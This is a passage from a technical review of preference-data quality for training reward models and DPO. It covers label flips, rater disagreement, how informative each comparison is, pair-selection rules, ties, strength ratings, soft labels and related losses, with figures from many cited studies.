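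The simulation by Luo and colleagues suggests why correcting for random label flips is not enough. When flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, DPO's error in direction averaged 0.591, compared with 0.383 for random flips. rDPO, which corrects for random flips, had almost the same error (0.592) because it changes the size of the learned preferences but not their direction. Even RW-DPO only reduced the error to 0.566, compared with 0.153 for correct labels.

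To check whether a model has learned to prefer short answers, a developer can split the test pairs into those where the better answer is longer and those where it is shorter. A model with this bias will do badly on the first group and well on the second, even if its overall accuracy has hardly changed. This works only if the test labels don't have the same bias.

### How closely artificial flips resemble rater error

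Artificial flips add to any errors already in the labels. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of HH-RLHF's original labels are wrong, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers. The rate could be higher. If every pair had a right answer and both groups erred equally often, each would be wrong about 24% of the time. Participants in Wu's choice-blindness experiment agreed with the existing labels even less often, on 56.1% of pairs. If 15% of labels are already wrong, swapping 16.3% at random brings the total to about 26%, so DeBERTa's margin may have halved at a true error rate above 16.3%.

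Several of the DPO experiments contain no human choices. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model's scores, and Gao and colleagues took theirs from a reward model. Models also judged the resulting answers. These experiments show how training responds to wrong labels, but not what kinds of errors people make or whether people would notice the difference in the answers.

Random flips probably do less harm than real rater errors, because raters who stop reading early or prefer longer answers err in a consistent direction. The length-dependent flips are closer to real errors but still artificial. Cho, Kim and Kim made the data favour shorter answers, whereas human raters usually favour longer ones. A slight length bias also changes only some of a rater's choices, mostly when the answers are close in quality, while an experimenter can reverse labels on pairs that no rater would get wrong.

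The idea of a flipped label does not fit contested pairs, because a rater in the minority has not made a mistake. Cho, Ahn and Yun checked how PLC-DPO handles such pairs in MultiPref. On average, it assigned the possibility that a label was uninformative a weight of 0.081 when raters were unanimous, 0.090 when they diverged and 0.100 when most declared a tie. The weights are in the right order, but they differ so little that the method would treat contested and unanimous pairs almost alike.

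Large errors can also enter a dataset even when raters make no mistakes. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. People discovered the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

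## What makes a comparison informative

A model learns most from a correct label when it could not have predicted the label, most raters would have made the same choice, and the two answers differ in something the model still has to learn. Few pairs meet all three conditions, and studies that select pairs using only one of them have reached opposite conclusions.

### Three meanings of difficulty

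Researchers call a pair difficult when it has any of these properties:

- a small margin, because the model gives the two answers similar scores
- a small quality gap, because the answers are about equally good by the standard that raters are supposed to apply
- a split among raters, because neither answer has a large majority

Two nearly identical answers have all three. Other pairs have only one or two:

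| Pair | Model's margin | Quality gap | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer in slightly different words | Near zero | Near zero | Split at random |
| Two proofs, one with an error that the model cannot detect | Near zero | Large | Agree, if they can check the proofs |
| A blunt reply and a comforting one | Large, if the model has learned to favour comfort | None that all raters would accept | Split by taste |
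| A correct short answer and a long one with an error in its last paragraph | Large in the wrong direction, if the model favours length | Large | Split, if some stop reading early |

The pair of proofs is the best one to label because the model cannot yet rank them and a qualified rater can. The last pair is equally useful, but only if the rater reads to the end.

A developer can easily compute the margin from the model, but measuring a split among raters requires several raters per pair. Researchers can't measure the quality gap directly, so they usually estimate it with a separate reward model, which introduces its own errors.

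### The Fisher information in one label

Fisher information measures how precisely a label lets an analyst estimate a model's parameters. The simplest case is a score that adds up weighted features, such as length and accuracy:

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

The list φ(x, y) describes the answer, and training estimates the weights w. In a neural reward model, φ can be the output of the last hidden layer. If d is the features of answer A minus those of answer B, the Bradley-Terry model gives p = σ(w · d).

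Let z be 1 if the rater chooses A and 0 if the rater chooses B. The log-probability of the label is z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p). The slope of p with respect to w is p(1 − p)d, so the slope of the log-probability simplifies to

(z − p)d

The Fisher information is the average of this slope's outer product with itself. The average of (z − p)² is the variance of one choice, p(1 − p), which gives

I = p(1 − p) d dᵀ

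The entry in row i and column j of the outer product d dᵀ is d_i × d_j. Information from independent labels adds up, and the inverse of the sum approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights.

| Share who prefer A (p) | p(1 − p) | Labels needed to match one label at 50%, for the same d | Information about the weight when one feature explains the whole preference |
|---|---|---|---|
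| 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.1875 | 1.3 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 | 0.43 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 | 0.21 |

The third column holds the feature difference constant. Raters can split evenly on a pair with a large difference if, for example, the longer answer is also less accurate. The last column assumes that the answers can differ in only one feature, with a weight of 1. Raters then split evenly only when that feature doesn't differ, so the label provides no information about its weight. In the extreme case of two identical answers, p(1 − p) is at its maximum, but the label provides no information at all because d is zero.

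In the one-feature case, the information peaks at about 0.44, when 92% of raters prefer A. This fits with *Reviving The Classics*, in which Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) recommend comparing answers with moderate differences in score. They point out that a chess match between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player.

Near-even pairs can be informative about the size of a preference, but they need the most labels to show which response raters prefer. With 100 labels on one pair, the standard error of the estimated margin, in log-odds, is 0.2 if raters split evenly and about 1.0 if 99% of them prefer A. But in the second case the margin is 4.6, so its sign is hardly in doubt.

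The outer product also shows why a dataset needs variety. Suppose that in every pair, one answer is a unit longer and a unit less accurate than the other. An even split shows that raters give length and accuracy equal weight, but both weights could be 0 or both could be 5. More pairs of the same kind cannot determine which. The analyst also needs pairs that differ in length alone or in accuracy alone. Style control has the same difficulty separating length from quality when longer answers tend to be better.

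### The model's uncertainty and the raters' split

A prediction of 50% can reflect uncertainty about what raters want or good evidence that they are evenly divided. A label adds much information only in the first case. Expected information gain distinguishes the two cases by estimating how much a label would narrow down the possible explanations of what raters want.

Take several hypotheses about raters' preferences, each of which predicts a probability that the next rater will choose A. The uncertainty of a prediction, in bits, is its entropy:

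H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The expected information gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. The part subtracted is the uncertainty that would remain even if the developer knew which hypothesis was right. These are the results for two equally likely hypotheses:

| Predictions | Average | Uncertainty about the label | Uncertainty that would remain | Information gain |
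|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

In the top row, one vote for A raises the probability of the second hypothesis from 50% to 90%. In the next row, a vote for A leaves the probabilities unchanged because it is equally likely under both hypotheses. An ordinary reward model outputs only the average, so it cannot distinguish these two pairs. A developer can train several reward models on different samples of the data and compare their predictions. Another label is likely to help if the models disagree, but probably won't if they all predict an even split.

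Information gain and Fisher information are closely related. When the remaining uncertainty about the margin m is small, the gain in natural units (1.44 bits each) is roughly

½ p(1 − p) Var(m)

Here Var(m) is the variance of the margin across the hypotheses. It falls as labels accumulate, so a contested pair is worth labelling at first but later stops being informative, even though its p(1 − p) stays at the maximum.

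Qi and colleagues partly justify their preference for small margins by pointing out that the entropy of the predicted choice is highest at 50%. In that argument, all of the uncertainty in the third column of the table counts as something to learn, but on a contested pair most of it is disagreement among raters.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Active selection uses a model to help choose the pairs that raters judge next. Shen, Sun and Ton compared eight selection rules for reward models, using prompts from HH-RLHF and answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs, and used each rule to select 125 to 1,000 of them. They then added the new labels to the training data and retrained the reward model.

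The most successful rule was D-optimal design, which picks the batch for which the sum of the information matrices has the largest determinant. This roughly minimizes the volume of the region of plausible weights. The determinant is zero if the batch leaves any combination of weights unmeasured, so the rule would avoid a batch in which length and accuracy always trade off in the same way. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents this approach as an alternative to rules of thumb.

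Two simpler selection rules did worse than D-optimal design. One chose pairs whose predicted win probability was closest to 50%, which favours uncertain outcomes but ignores whether the answers differ. The other chose pairs with the largest predicted gaps, which often have obvious winners. D-optimal design also gave more consistent results between runs, and it improved with smaller batches because the reward model used to choose each batch was more up to date.

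Every rule generally became more efficient when it could also pair answers to different prompts, and the rule that selected pairs with 50% predictions improved most. One likely reason is that equally scored answers to the same prompt are often similar, while those to different prompts can differ in many features. People might not be able to make such comparisons reliably, since a rater might have to decide whether a recipe answers one question better than legal advice answers another.

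In these results, existing reward models supplied all the labels in place of human raters. A reward model applies one standard to every pair and doesn't get tired or skip text. D-optimal design uses p(1 − p), which is high for an evenly split pair whatever the cause of the split. With real raters, it could use part of the labelling budget on contested pairs, where the labels measure how opinion is split rather than which answer is better.

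### Easy pairs or hard ones

Two 2025 studies rank pairs in nearly the same way but keep opposite ends of the ranking. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) train DPO models on half of a dataset and measure their loss on the other half. They discard the pairs with the highest loss, where the model's margin most contradicts the label. Qi and colleagues use a model already preference-trained on other data and keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins, including negative ones.

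Gao and colleagues first checked that a pair's difficulty is consistent across training runs. For 300 test pairs, they recorded the training step after which a model reliably preferred the chosen answer. Across runs with different data and random seeds, models learned the pairs in much the same order. The step at which a pair was learned had a correlation of about 0.93 with the loss for each of the four models they tested.

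Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were trained on UltraFeedback and a smaller, cleaner dataset. They consistently did better when trained on only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs than on all of them. The order of the pairs made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs to test whether they were mislabelled. This didn't help, and they conclude that label noise is not the main cause. But reversing labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% of the hardest pairs had wrong labels, reversing all the labels would leave 70% wrong. The test also can't rule out that the pairs are contested, since reversing evenly split labels leaves them evenly split.

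Their own explanation is that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. In support, they found that the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Every model was given the same labels, so label errors cannot fully explain the difference, although larger models may also tolerate errors better.

Qi and colleagues compared the two approaches, using 10% of the data for each. The table shows how often models trained with DPO won on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model, here GPT-4o, compares their answers with those of a baseline.

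| Dataset | Lowest margins, 10% | Random 10% | Method of Gao and colleagues, 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (Reddit votes) | 16.7% | 15.5% | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| Skywork | 19.4% | 18.6% | 18.6% | 17.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 19.5% | 17.5% | 15.7% | 16.8% |
| RLHFlow | 19.4% | 18.1% | 17.8% | 17.9% |

Comparisons with the lowest margins gave the best results in all four cases. But a random 10% also beat the full dataset in three of them, so difficulty doesn't explain all of the advantage over the full dataset. Choosing low margins added 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points over random selection.

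The comparison also puts Gao and colleagues' method at a disadvantage, because they kept half of UltraFeedback. The easiest tenth of a dataset contains the pairs a model can learn least from, so a rule that works well when keeping 50% of the pairs may fail when keeping only 10%.

Selecting only the lowest-margin pairs can also hurt performance. Reward models trained on the lowest-margin 10% of SHP scored 0.706 on RewardBench, compared with 0.701 for the full dataset, but those trained on only the lowest 5% scored 0.628. Halving the data may account for part of this drop. The lowest 5% are also the pairs whose labels most strongly contradict the model used to select them, so they probably contain the highest proportion of labeling errors.

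The evidence for selecting low-margin pairs is weaker for reward models than for DPO. On three of the four datasets, training on all the pairs gave a higher total score than training on the selected ones. On Skywork, accuracy on reasoning questions was 83.5% with the full dataset, 61.4% with the selected pairs and 63.4% with random pairs. A small subset can match the average score of the full dataset and still lose most of the full dataset's benefit on one kind of task.

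### Evidence for large gaps

Other studies favour pairs in which one answer is clearly better. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, generated four images for each prompt and scored them with a reward model. They then compared DPO training on all six possible pairs, on only the pair with the largest score gap and on only the pair with the smallest. Training on the largest gaps was fastest and gave the best final result, while training on the smallest gaps gave the worst.

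Chen and colleagues explain this with four images that score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. DPO initially gives the pair scoring 0.9 and 0.1 the same weight as the pair scoring 0.07 and 0.05, although the second gap may be only noise in the scores. However, in the pair with the largest gap, the chosen image is always the best of the four, so the model may have benefited from better examples rather than wider gaps. Cai and colleagues cite a study of DPO on text which found that the quality of the chosen answer often matters more than its contrast with the rejected one.

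Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, give a theoretical argument for using pairs with a large gap in quality. They prove an upper bound on the size of DPO's gradient during training. The bound is smaller when the training data favours such pairs and the model also gives the better answer in them a higher probability. They interpret a smaller bound as faster convergence. But a pair's gradient also shrinks when the model already ranks it correctly by a wide margin. A small gradient can therefore mean that the model has little left to learn from the data, and the bound doesn't show that the trained model writes better answers.

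### A range of agreement

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) measures difficulty by how much raters disagree. It uses OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, some of which were judged by many raters. For example, 22 raters split evenly on one pair of summaries, while all 22 chose the same summary in another.

Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the lowest rater agreement, one with the highest, one with a range of agreement, and one selected at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set. The model trained on a range of agreement was the most accurate on 1,267 test comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the least accurate. They also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, and the table gives the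 rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that training on different levels of agreement teaches a reward model different aspects of quality. They acknowledge, however, that the random set had nearly the same mix of agreement as the range set, which was chosen to span different levels of agreement. Yet those two sets gave correlations of 0.69 and 0.35 for factual consistency. If two similar sets can differ that much, the differences between the range, random and highest-agreement sets may be largely due to chance.

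The failure of the lowest-agreement set is more convincing. When 11 raters choose each summary, a single label is equally likely to favor either one. Many such labels would show that the preference is close to even, which is useful for estimating its size and consistent with Fisher information being highest for an even split. But they give almost no help with ranking one summary above another, which is what the accuracy test measures. The summaries in these pairs may also have differed very little.

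### How far the results fit together

The expected training signal from one random rater's label explains much of the conflict. It is p − σ(m), where p is the share of raters who prefer response A and σ(m) is the model's predicted probability of that preference at margin m. At a margin of zero, the signal is 0.45 if 95% of raters prefer A but only 0.10 if 60% do, and it shrinks as the model learns the preference. Selecting pairs with small margins finds those the model has not yet learned, but some of them have no clear majority to learn from. Labels are reliable when the quality gap is large, though the model may already predict many of them.

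Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two. They measure a pair's potential as

|gap in the reward model's scores| − |margin in the model being trained|

DPO's margin should match the reward gap once training is complete, so the difference between them estimates how much the model still has to learn. When Huang and colleagues trained two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, on the top 40% of pairs, ranking pairs by this difference gave better results than ranking them by the reward gap or the margin alone.

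The absolute values are meant to protect against errors in the reward model. In one example, the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the language model favoured the correct one by 5.5. Without absolute values, the potential would be 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, almost seven times the dataset average, so the selection would favour a pair with a wrong label. With them, it is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. But the potential is also 0.7 when the reward model is right and the language model is wrong by these same margins, so the selection also excludes the pairs that could correct the language model's most confident mistakes.

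*Less is More* (2025) treats a small margin in the opposite way. It gives low priority to any pair with a small margin according to even one source, whether a reward model or a DPO model. The disagreement is partly about what the margin represents, which depends on the model that produced it. In *Less is More*, the margins come from small models trained on a sample of the dataset, so they serve as a second opinion on which answer is better. Huang and colleagues use the margin to measure what the model has already learned.

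The conflict between Qi and Gao is harder to resolve, since both rank pairs by the margins of a model other than the one they train. Their results are compatible if the best pairs are moderately hard, enough to improve the model but not so hard that the label is probably wrong or the model can't learn from them. The right range depends on the amount of data, the error rate and the size of the model, so a cut-off that works for one dataset may not work for another.

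Only Gooding and Mansoor measured how much people disagreed. Most of the other experiments used labels from models, and a model can score two responses far apart even when people are evenly split between them. A selection rule that performs well on such labels could still favour contested pairs when people supply the labels.

### How different the two answers should be

A reward model learns only from the difference between the two answers in a pair, so near-duplicates should be poor training data. Shen and colleagues (2024) compared four datasets and found many more near-duplicates in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. HH-RLHF's answers come from models of the same family, which may be one reason. The researchers then compared reward models trained only on dissimilar pairs, whose answer embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.8, with models trained on random pairs. Dissimilar pairs often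 improved a reward model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with 1 billion or more.

Larger models may be better at detecting a small but important difference. Similarity of wording is also only a rough guide to d. Changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong while barely changing its embedding, and two answers can be equally good without sharing a sentence.

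In October 2026, Cai and colleagues tested how the source of the rejected answer affects DPO in programming and mathematics. Each chosen answer was a correct solution from a stronger model, and each rejected answer was a wrong one from either the model being trained or a smaller model. For models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, wrong answers from every smaller source gave better results on programming than the model's own. When the researchers gradually replaced a 14-billion-parameter model's own wrong answers with those of a 1-billion-parameter model, the larger model's success rate rose from 59.7% to 63.3%.

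One explanation is that a strong model's wrong answers are too similar to the correct answer to provide much contrast. To test this, Cai and colleagues generated eight wrong answers per prompt from the same source and chose among them by how probable each was under the model about to be trained. They compared only answers of similar length that passed the same share of tests. With one source, choosing improbable answers gave a success rate of 63.1%, versus 61.9% for probable ones.

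The rejected answer still has to be relevant. Training with gibberish of the same length in its place helped little more than further training on the chosen answers alone, except at 7 billion parameters, where the gain was larger. Wrong answers taken from other prompts did better than gibberish at every model size. This suggests that part of what the model learns applies to the task in general, not just to one mistake.

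A comparison can be informative even if neither answer is excellent. Cai and colleagues cite work in which pairs written by weaker models improved a stronger one. The model learns from the difference between the two answers, which can point towards better answers even when both are mediocre. In Cai and colleagues' own experiments, however, programs checked the answers, so the labels were correct by construction. Human raters can easily reject an obviously bad answer, but the comparison may only teach the model to avoid a fault it doesn't have.

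### What a dataset can measure

How developers generate answers determines which preferences raters can express. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, the formality component of every d is zero. The corresponding row and column of the information matrix are also zero, so no number of labels can show whether raters prefer a formal tone.

Movva and colleagues call the features that vary within pairs a dataset's measurable preferences, and the features that predict raters' choices its expressed preferences. In their example, answers reflect either secular or traditional values. If both answers in every pair share the same outlook, the dataset can't show which outlook people prefer, even if the raters hold strong views.

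PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the information in a comparison depends on how its answers are sampled. Participants in both datasets received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, with settings that make the wording more random. Community Alignment's answers came from one model, which was prompted to give four answers with diverse values.

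The pairs in PRISM differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. One answer declines to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic in 20% of pairs, and one asserts a definite view in 23%. The pairs in Community Alignment are fairly similar in style but differ in content. One answer emphasises sustainability in 13% of pairs, recommends less well-known options in 13%, and offers practical steps instead of advice about mindset in 15%. PRISM is therefore better for learning how people feel about refusals, while Community Alignment is better for learning which values and suggestions they prefer.

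The two datasets also had different raters and prompts, so the comparison is not a controlled test of sampling. Movva and colleagues still consider the sampling methods the likely cause. Their method may also miss features that rarely vary.

Preferences about rare differences also take more comparisons to measure precisely. In PRISM, only 4% of pairs differ in whether an answer gives substantive information about abortion. At that rate, 10,000 comparisons include about 400 that can be used to measure the preference, with a standard error of up to 2.5 percentage points. For a feature that differs in 23% of pairs, the standard error is about 1 point.

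Asking a model for varied answers can also lead it to add irrelevant content. In Community Alignment, raters disliked irrelevant mentions of sustainability, but they may have been reacting to the forced contrast between answers rather than expressing their values. Developers can look for such problems before paying for labels, because they need only the answers to find which features vary.

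## How to collect, combine and weight contested labels

When nearly all raters prefer the same answer, it matters little which options they see or how their labels are combined. On a contested pair, these choices determine whether the training data shows a split, a narrow win or unanimous agreement. The options come first, because no later step can recover a tie or a strong preference that raters could not express.

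### Ties and forced choices

A forced choice can bring out small differences. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each answer's helpfulness separately and also compared the two answers directly. Wang and colleagues found that when the helpfulness scores were equal, the direct comparisons still favoured one answer in 45.5% of cases.

However, when a rater sees no difference, a forced choice adds noise. At a margin of zero, each such label pushes the margin up or down by 1/2 at random. A recorded tie can instead serve as a soft label of 0.5, which pulls the margin towards zero without the randomness. Developers often discard ties. *ResponseRank*, for example, ignores ties in MultiPref for both training and testing.

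A tie may also mean the rater has no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of responses. A separate option for raters who cannot judge a pair would stop their uncertainty from counting as evidence that the answers are equally good.

### Strength ratings

Raters seem to use strength scales fairly consistently. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the combined strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, and 93.4% of the strongest preferences came with a difference of 3 or 4 points. But the same annotators made both judgments while looking at the same two answers, so the scores are not an independent check.

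When raters disagree about a pair, taking into account how strongly they prefer a response can change which one wins. Suppose 60 of 100 raters find A slightly better (−1) and 40 find B much better (3). A majority vote picks A, but the average score is 0.6, which rounds to 1, meaning B is slightly better. Letting B win makes sense if those 40 raters really care more, but not if they simply use the ends of the scale more freely, as one of HelpSteer3's two groups of annotators may have done.

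### One label per pair or several

If each rater has a 75% chance of picking the answer most raters would pick, a majority vote of three raters gives that answer 84% of the time, and a vote of five gives it 90% of the time. If each rater's chance is 60%, the figures are only 65% and 68%. Repeated labels therefore help less on close pairs, where a single label is also less reliable.

*Clean or Annotate* (2021) studies how to spend a fixed labelling budget, comparing 12,000 examples labelled once with 4,000 labelled three times. The table applies that budget to preference pairs. Information is measured in bits. One bit is enough to establish which of two answers the majority prefers if each was equally likely to be the preferred one beforehand. "Verdicts" means the developer keeps only the majority's choice for each pair, and "votes" means the developer keeps every label.

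| Labels per pair | Pairs | Bits from verdicts (0.75) | Bits from votes (0.75) | Bits from verdicts (0.6) | Bits from votes (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 2,265 | 2,265 | 349 | 349 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 1,499 | 1,786 | 257 | 335 |
| 5 | 2,400 | 1,248 | 1,475 | 236 | 323 |

Labeling three pairs once each always provides more information than labeling one pair three times, and it covers more prompts and more of the ways in which answers can differ. But on close pairs, most of the disadvantage of repeating labels comes from taking the majority vote, which treats a 2–1 split like a 3–0 win. If each label has a 0.6 chance of being correct, a developer who repeats labels but keeps every vote gets only 4% less information than one who labels new pairs (335 bits against 349).

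Repeated labels also reveal disagreement. Three raters will split on 72% of pairs where 60% of raters prefer one response, but on only 14% of pairs where 95% do. A developer can estimate how common disagreement is by relabeling a sample of pairs. With 12,000 labels, a developer can label 10,000 pairs once and give 1,000 of them two more labels each, which estimates the overall agreement rate with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

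Repeated labels are more valuable in a test set than in training data, because a wrong test label makes a correct prediction count as an error. *ResponseRank* uses repeated labels only for testing. It trains on one randomly chosen label per MultiPref pair and tests on the majority of all four.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous choices between two answers establish only the average preference, however many votes a developer collects. The developer therefore cannot tell from these votes why raters disagree.

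### What majority votes and filters remove

Majority votes shrink a minority's influence, and keeping only unanimous pairs can almost eliminate it. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists. Suppose these annotators always choose paragraphs, everyone else always chooses lists, and the two responses in each pair differ only in format. Paragraphs then win 18% of pairs with one label each, 9% with a majority vote of three, and 1% of the pairs that remain if the developer keeps only those where all three annotators agree.

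The same arithmetic makes filters useful on questions of fact. If 18% of raters miss an error in a proof, requiring unanimity reduces the share of wrong verdicts to 1%. If the pairs are first sorted by type, a developer can therefore filter mathematics and code strictly and keep split votes on questions of taste.

HelpSteer2-Preference's filters removed about three pairs in ten. A reward model trained on the rest still has to score new pairs like those removed. It will do so using whatever it learned from pairs on which raters agreed, so removing contested pairs doesn't make its scores on them neutral.

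Developers can also filter raters, with similar risks. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters were more permissive, so removing them made the verdicts stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a different treatment for each kind of response:

- Exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight.
- Improve the question when raters form preferences on the spot.
- Fix the task, or screen the raters, when the task itself has failed.
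- Keep genuine preferences, including those that conflict.

Most preference datasets don't contain the repeated questions this sorting requires. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest even a small set of them could help, but say nobody has established how much checking is needed to improve the data noticeably.

### Soft labels and weights

The simplest way to preserve disagreement between raters is to keep every vote. If two of three raters choose A, training on all three labels gives the same average gradient as training once on a soft label of 2/3 for A. With few raters, the soft label is a poor estimate for any one pair, but the errors average out over many similar pairs.

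The alternative is to give contested pairs less weight. GDPO, the method in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, multiplies DPO's margin by 2p̂ − 1, where p̂ is the estimated share of raters who chose the more popular answer:

L_GDPO = −log σ((2p̂ − 1)m)

GDPO's factor is zero for an even split, so the pair has no effect. The factor is 0.2 for a 60% majority and 0.9 for a 95% majority. With a 60% majority, GDPO and an ordinary soft label both start with a push of 0.1. The soft label's push falls to zero at a margin of 0.405, where the model's prediction matches the split. GDPO's push is still 0.096 at that margin, and it keeps favouring the majority's answer at every larger margin.

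Soft labels therefore suit a model that should predict how raters divide, while GDPO suits one that should give the more popular answer and learn little from close votes. The GDPO paper argues that predicting the division can lead to worse answers. In a simulation with 100 possible actions, much of the training data came from a region with low rewards. Conservative DPO, trained on soft labels, matched the data and made a low-reward action the most likely, while DPO and GDPO shifted towards high-reward actions.

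GDPO also improved language models consistently on several benchmarks, but a language model simulated the vote shares. With real raters, a small panel would exaggerate the majority. If a population is evenly split, three raters will always produce a majority of at least two to one, and p̂ will average 0.75. GDPO would therefore give weight to pairs it should ignore.

### Losses that use strength

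HelpSteer2-Preference compares the plain loss, −log σ(m), with two versions that use the strength s of the preference: a margin loss, −log σ(m − s), and a scaled loss, −s log σ(m). In theory, the three losses can give very different results for a contested pair. In the earlier example, 60% of raters find A slightly better and 40% find B much better. Training on every label with the plain loss gives a margin of 0.405 in favour of A, and the margin loss gives almost the same result, 0.40. The scaled loss weights each label by its strength, so the totals are 0.6 × 1 for A and 0.4 × 3 for B, and the margin is log(0.6 / 1.2), or −0.69, which favours B.

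Wang and colleagues trained on one combined label per pair, so their experiments don't test this case. These are their 2024 results on RewardBench. Models in the last column began as regression models trained to predict helpfulness scores, and those in the other columns were trained from scratch.

| Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall, after regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
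| Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss had the best overall score both times, but not in every category. Among the models trained from scratch, the plain loss was best on reasoning and the margin loss on safety. When Wang and colleagues built the three losses into DPO, the trained models performed almost identically, scoring 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, which has a margin of error of about three points. A regression model trained only on helpfulness scores reached 93.0 on RewardBench, slightly above the best comparison-based model trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters less than whether training uses all the information in them.

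An adaptive margin avoids numerical strength ratings. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, from 2025, a labeller sees two pairs whose preferred answers are already known and says which preference is stronger. Training then pushes the margin of the stronger pair above the current margin of the weaker one:

L = −log σ(m_strong − m_weak)

The loss treats m_weak as a fixed number. Otherwise, the model could reduce the loss by learning to prefer the worse answer in the weaker pair. The loss also limits m_weak to a set range, because training was unstable without a limit.

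They tested the method on Llama 3.2 3B with UltraFeedback. In one experiment, they used the full dataset and determined which preference was stronger from the dataset's scores. In the other, they used GPT-4.1 to judge this for 5,000 pairs. The table shows how often a reward model scored each version's answers higher than plain DPO's.

| Version of DPO | Full dataset | 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 54.9% | 53.1% |
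| Margin equal to the score difference | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| Loss scaled by the score difference | 53.7% | 50.7% |
| Adaptive margin, random pairings | 62.4% | 62.2% |

Subtracting the score difference worked better than scaling by it in this test, which evaluates new answers. The reverse was true on RewardBench, but that benchmark tests choices between existing answers. On the 5,000 pairs, the scaled version predicted UltraFeedback's labels most accurately, at 64.0%, but its answers were barely better than plain DPO's.

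Results from a second version of the adaptive margin support the same conclusion. This version used every pair as the stronger preference equally often, so it compared weak preferences with each other more often. Its accuracy on the full dataset was 80.0%, compared with 71.2% for plain DPO, but its win rate was only 57.8%. Random strength labels did not reduce that accuracy, so the gain probably came from training more often on weak preferences, not from learning their relative strength.

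Neither experiment used human labels. A person would have to read four answers to two different prompts and decide, for example, whether the gap in quality between two recipes is larger than the gap between two poems. GPT-4.1's judgments matched the order implied by UltraFeedback's scores 75.4% of the time, but it is unknown how consistently people could make such judgments.

### Reward models on contested pairs

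Ordinary reward models favour one answer almost as strongly when raters disagree as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 new pairs from each. These are the average gaps between the two answers' scores for a regression model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores:

| How raters judged the pair | Average gap |
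|---|---|
| No one rejected the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Raters diverged | 1.22 |
| Raters strongly preferred opposite answers | 1.34 |
| Most raters saw a tie | 0.86 |

The gap on the most strongly contested pairs was 85% of the gap on agreed ones. A language model trained to maximize this reward model's scores would be rewarded nearly as much for satisfying one side of a dispute as for giving an answer that everyone preferred. LLM judges behave similarly. One picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and in 73.1% of its agreed ones.

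Training on every label made the models less confident about everything. On MultiPref's agreed pairs, the average probability that a Bradley-Terry model gave to its favoured answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67, and on agreed ties it fell from 0.66 to 0.58. In theory, training on every label should keep the margin near zero on an evenly split pair, but this applies to pairs in the training data. For a new pair, the model has to recognise from the text that people will disagree, and a single score can't represent strong preferences on both sides.

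### Modelling the spread of opinion

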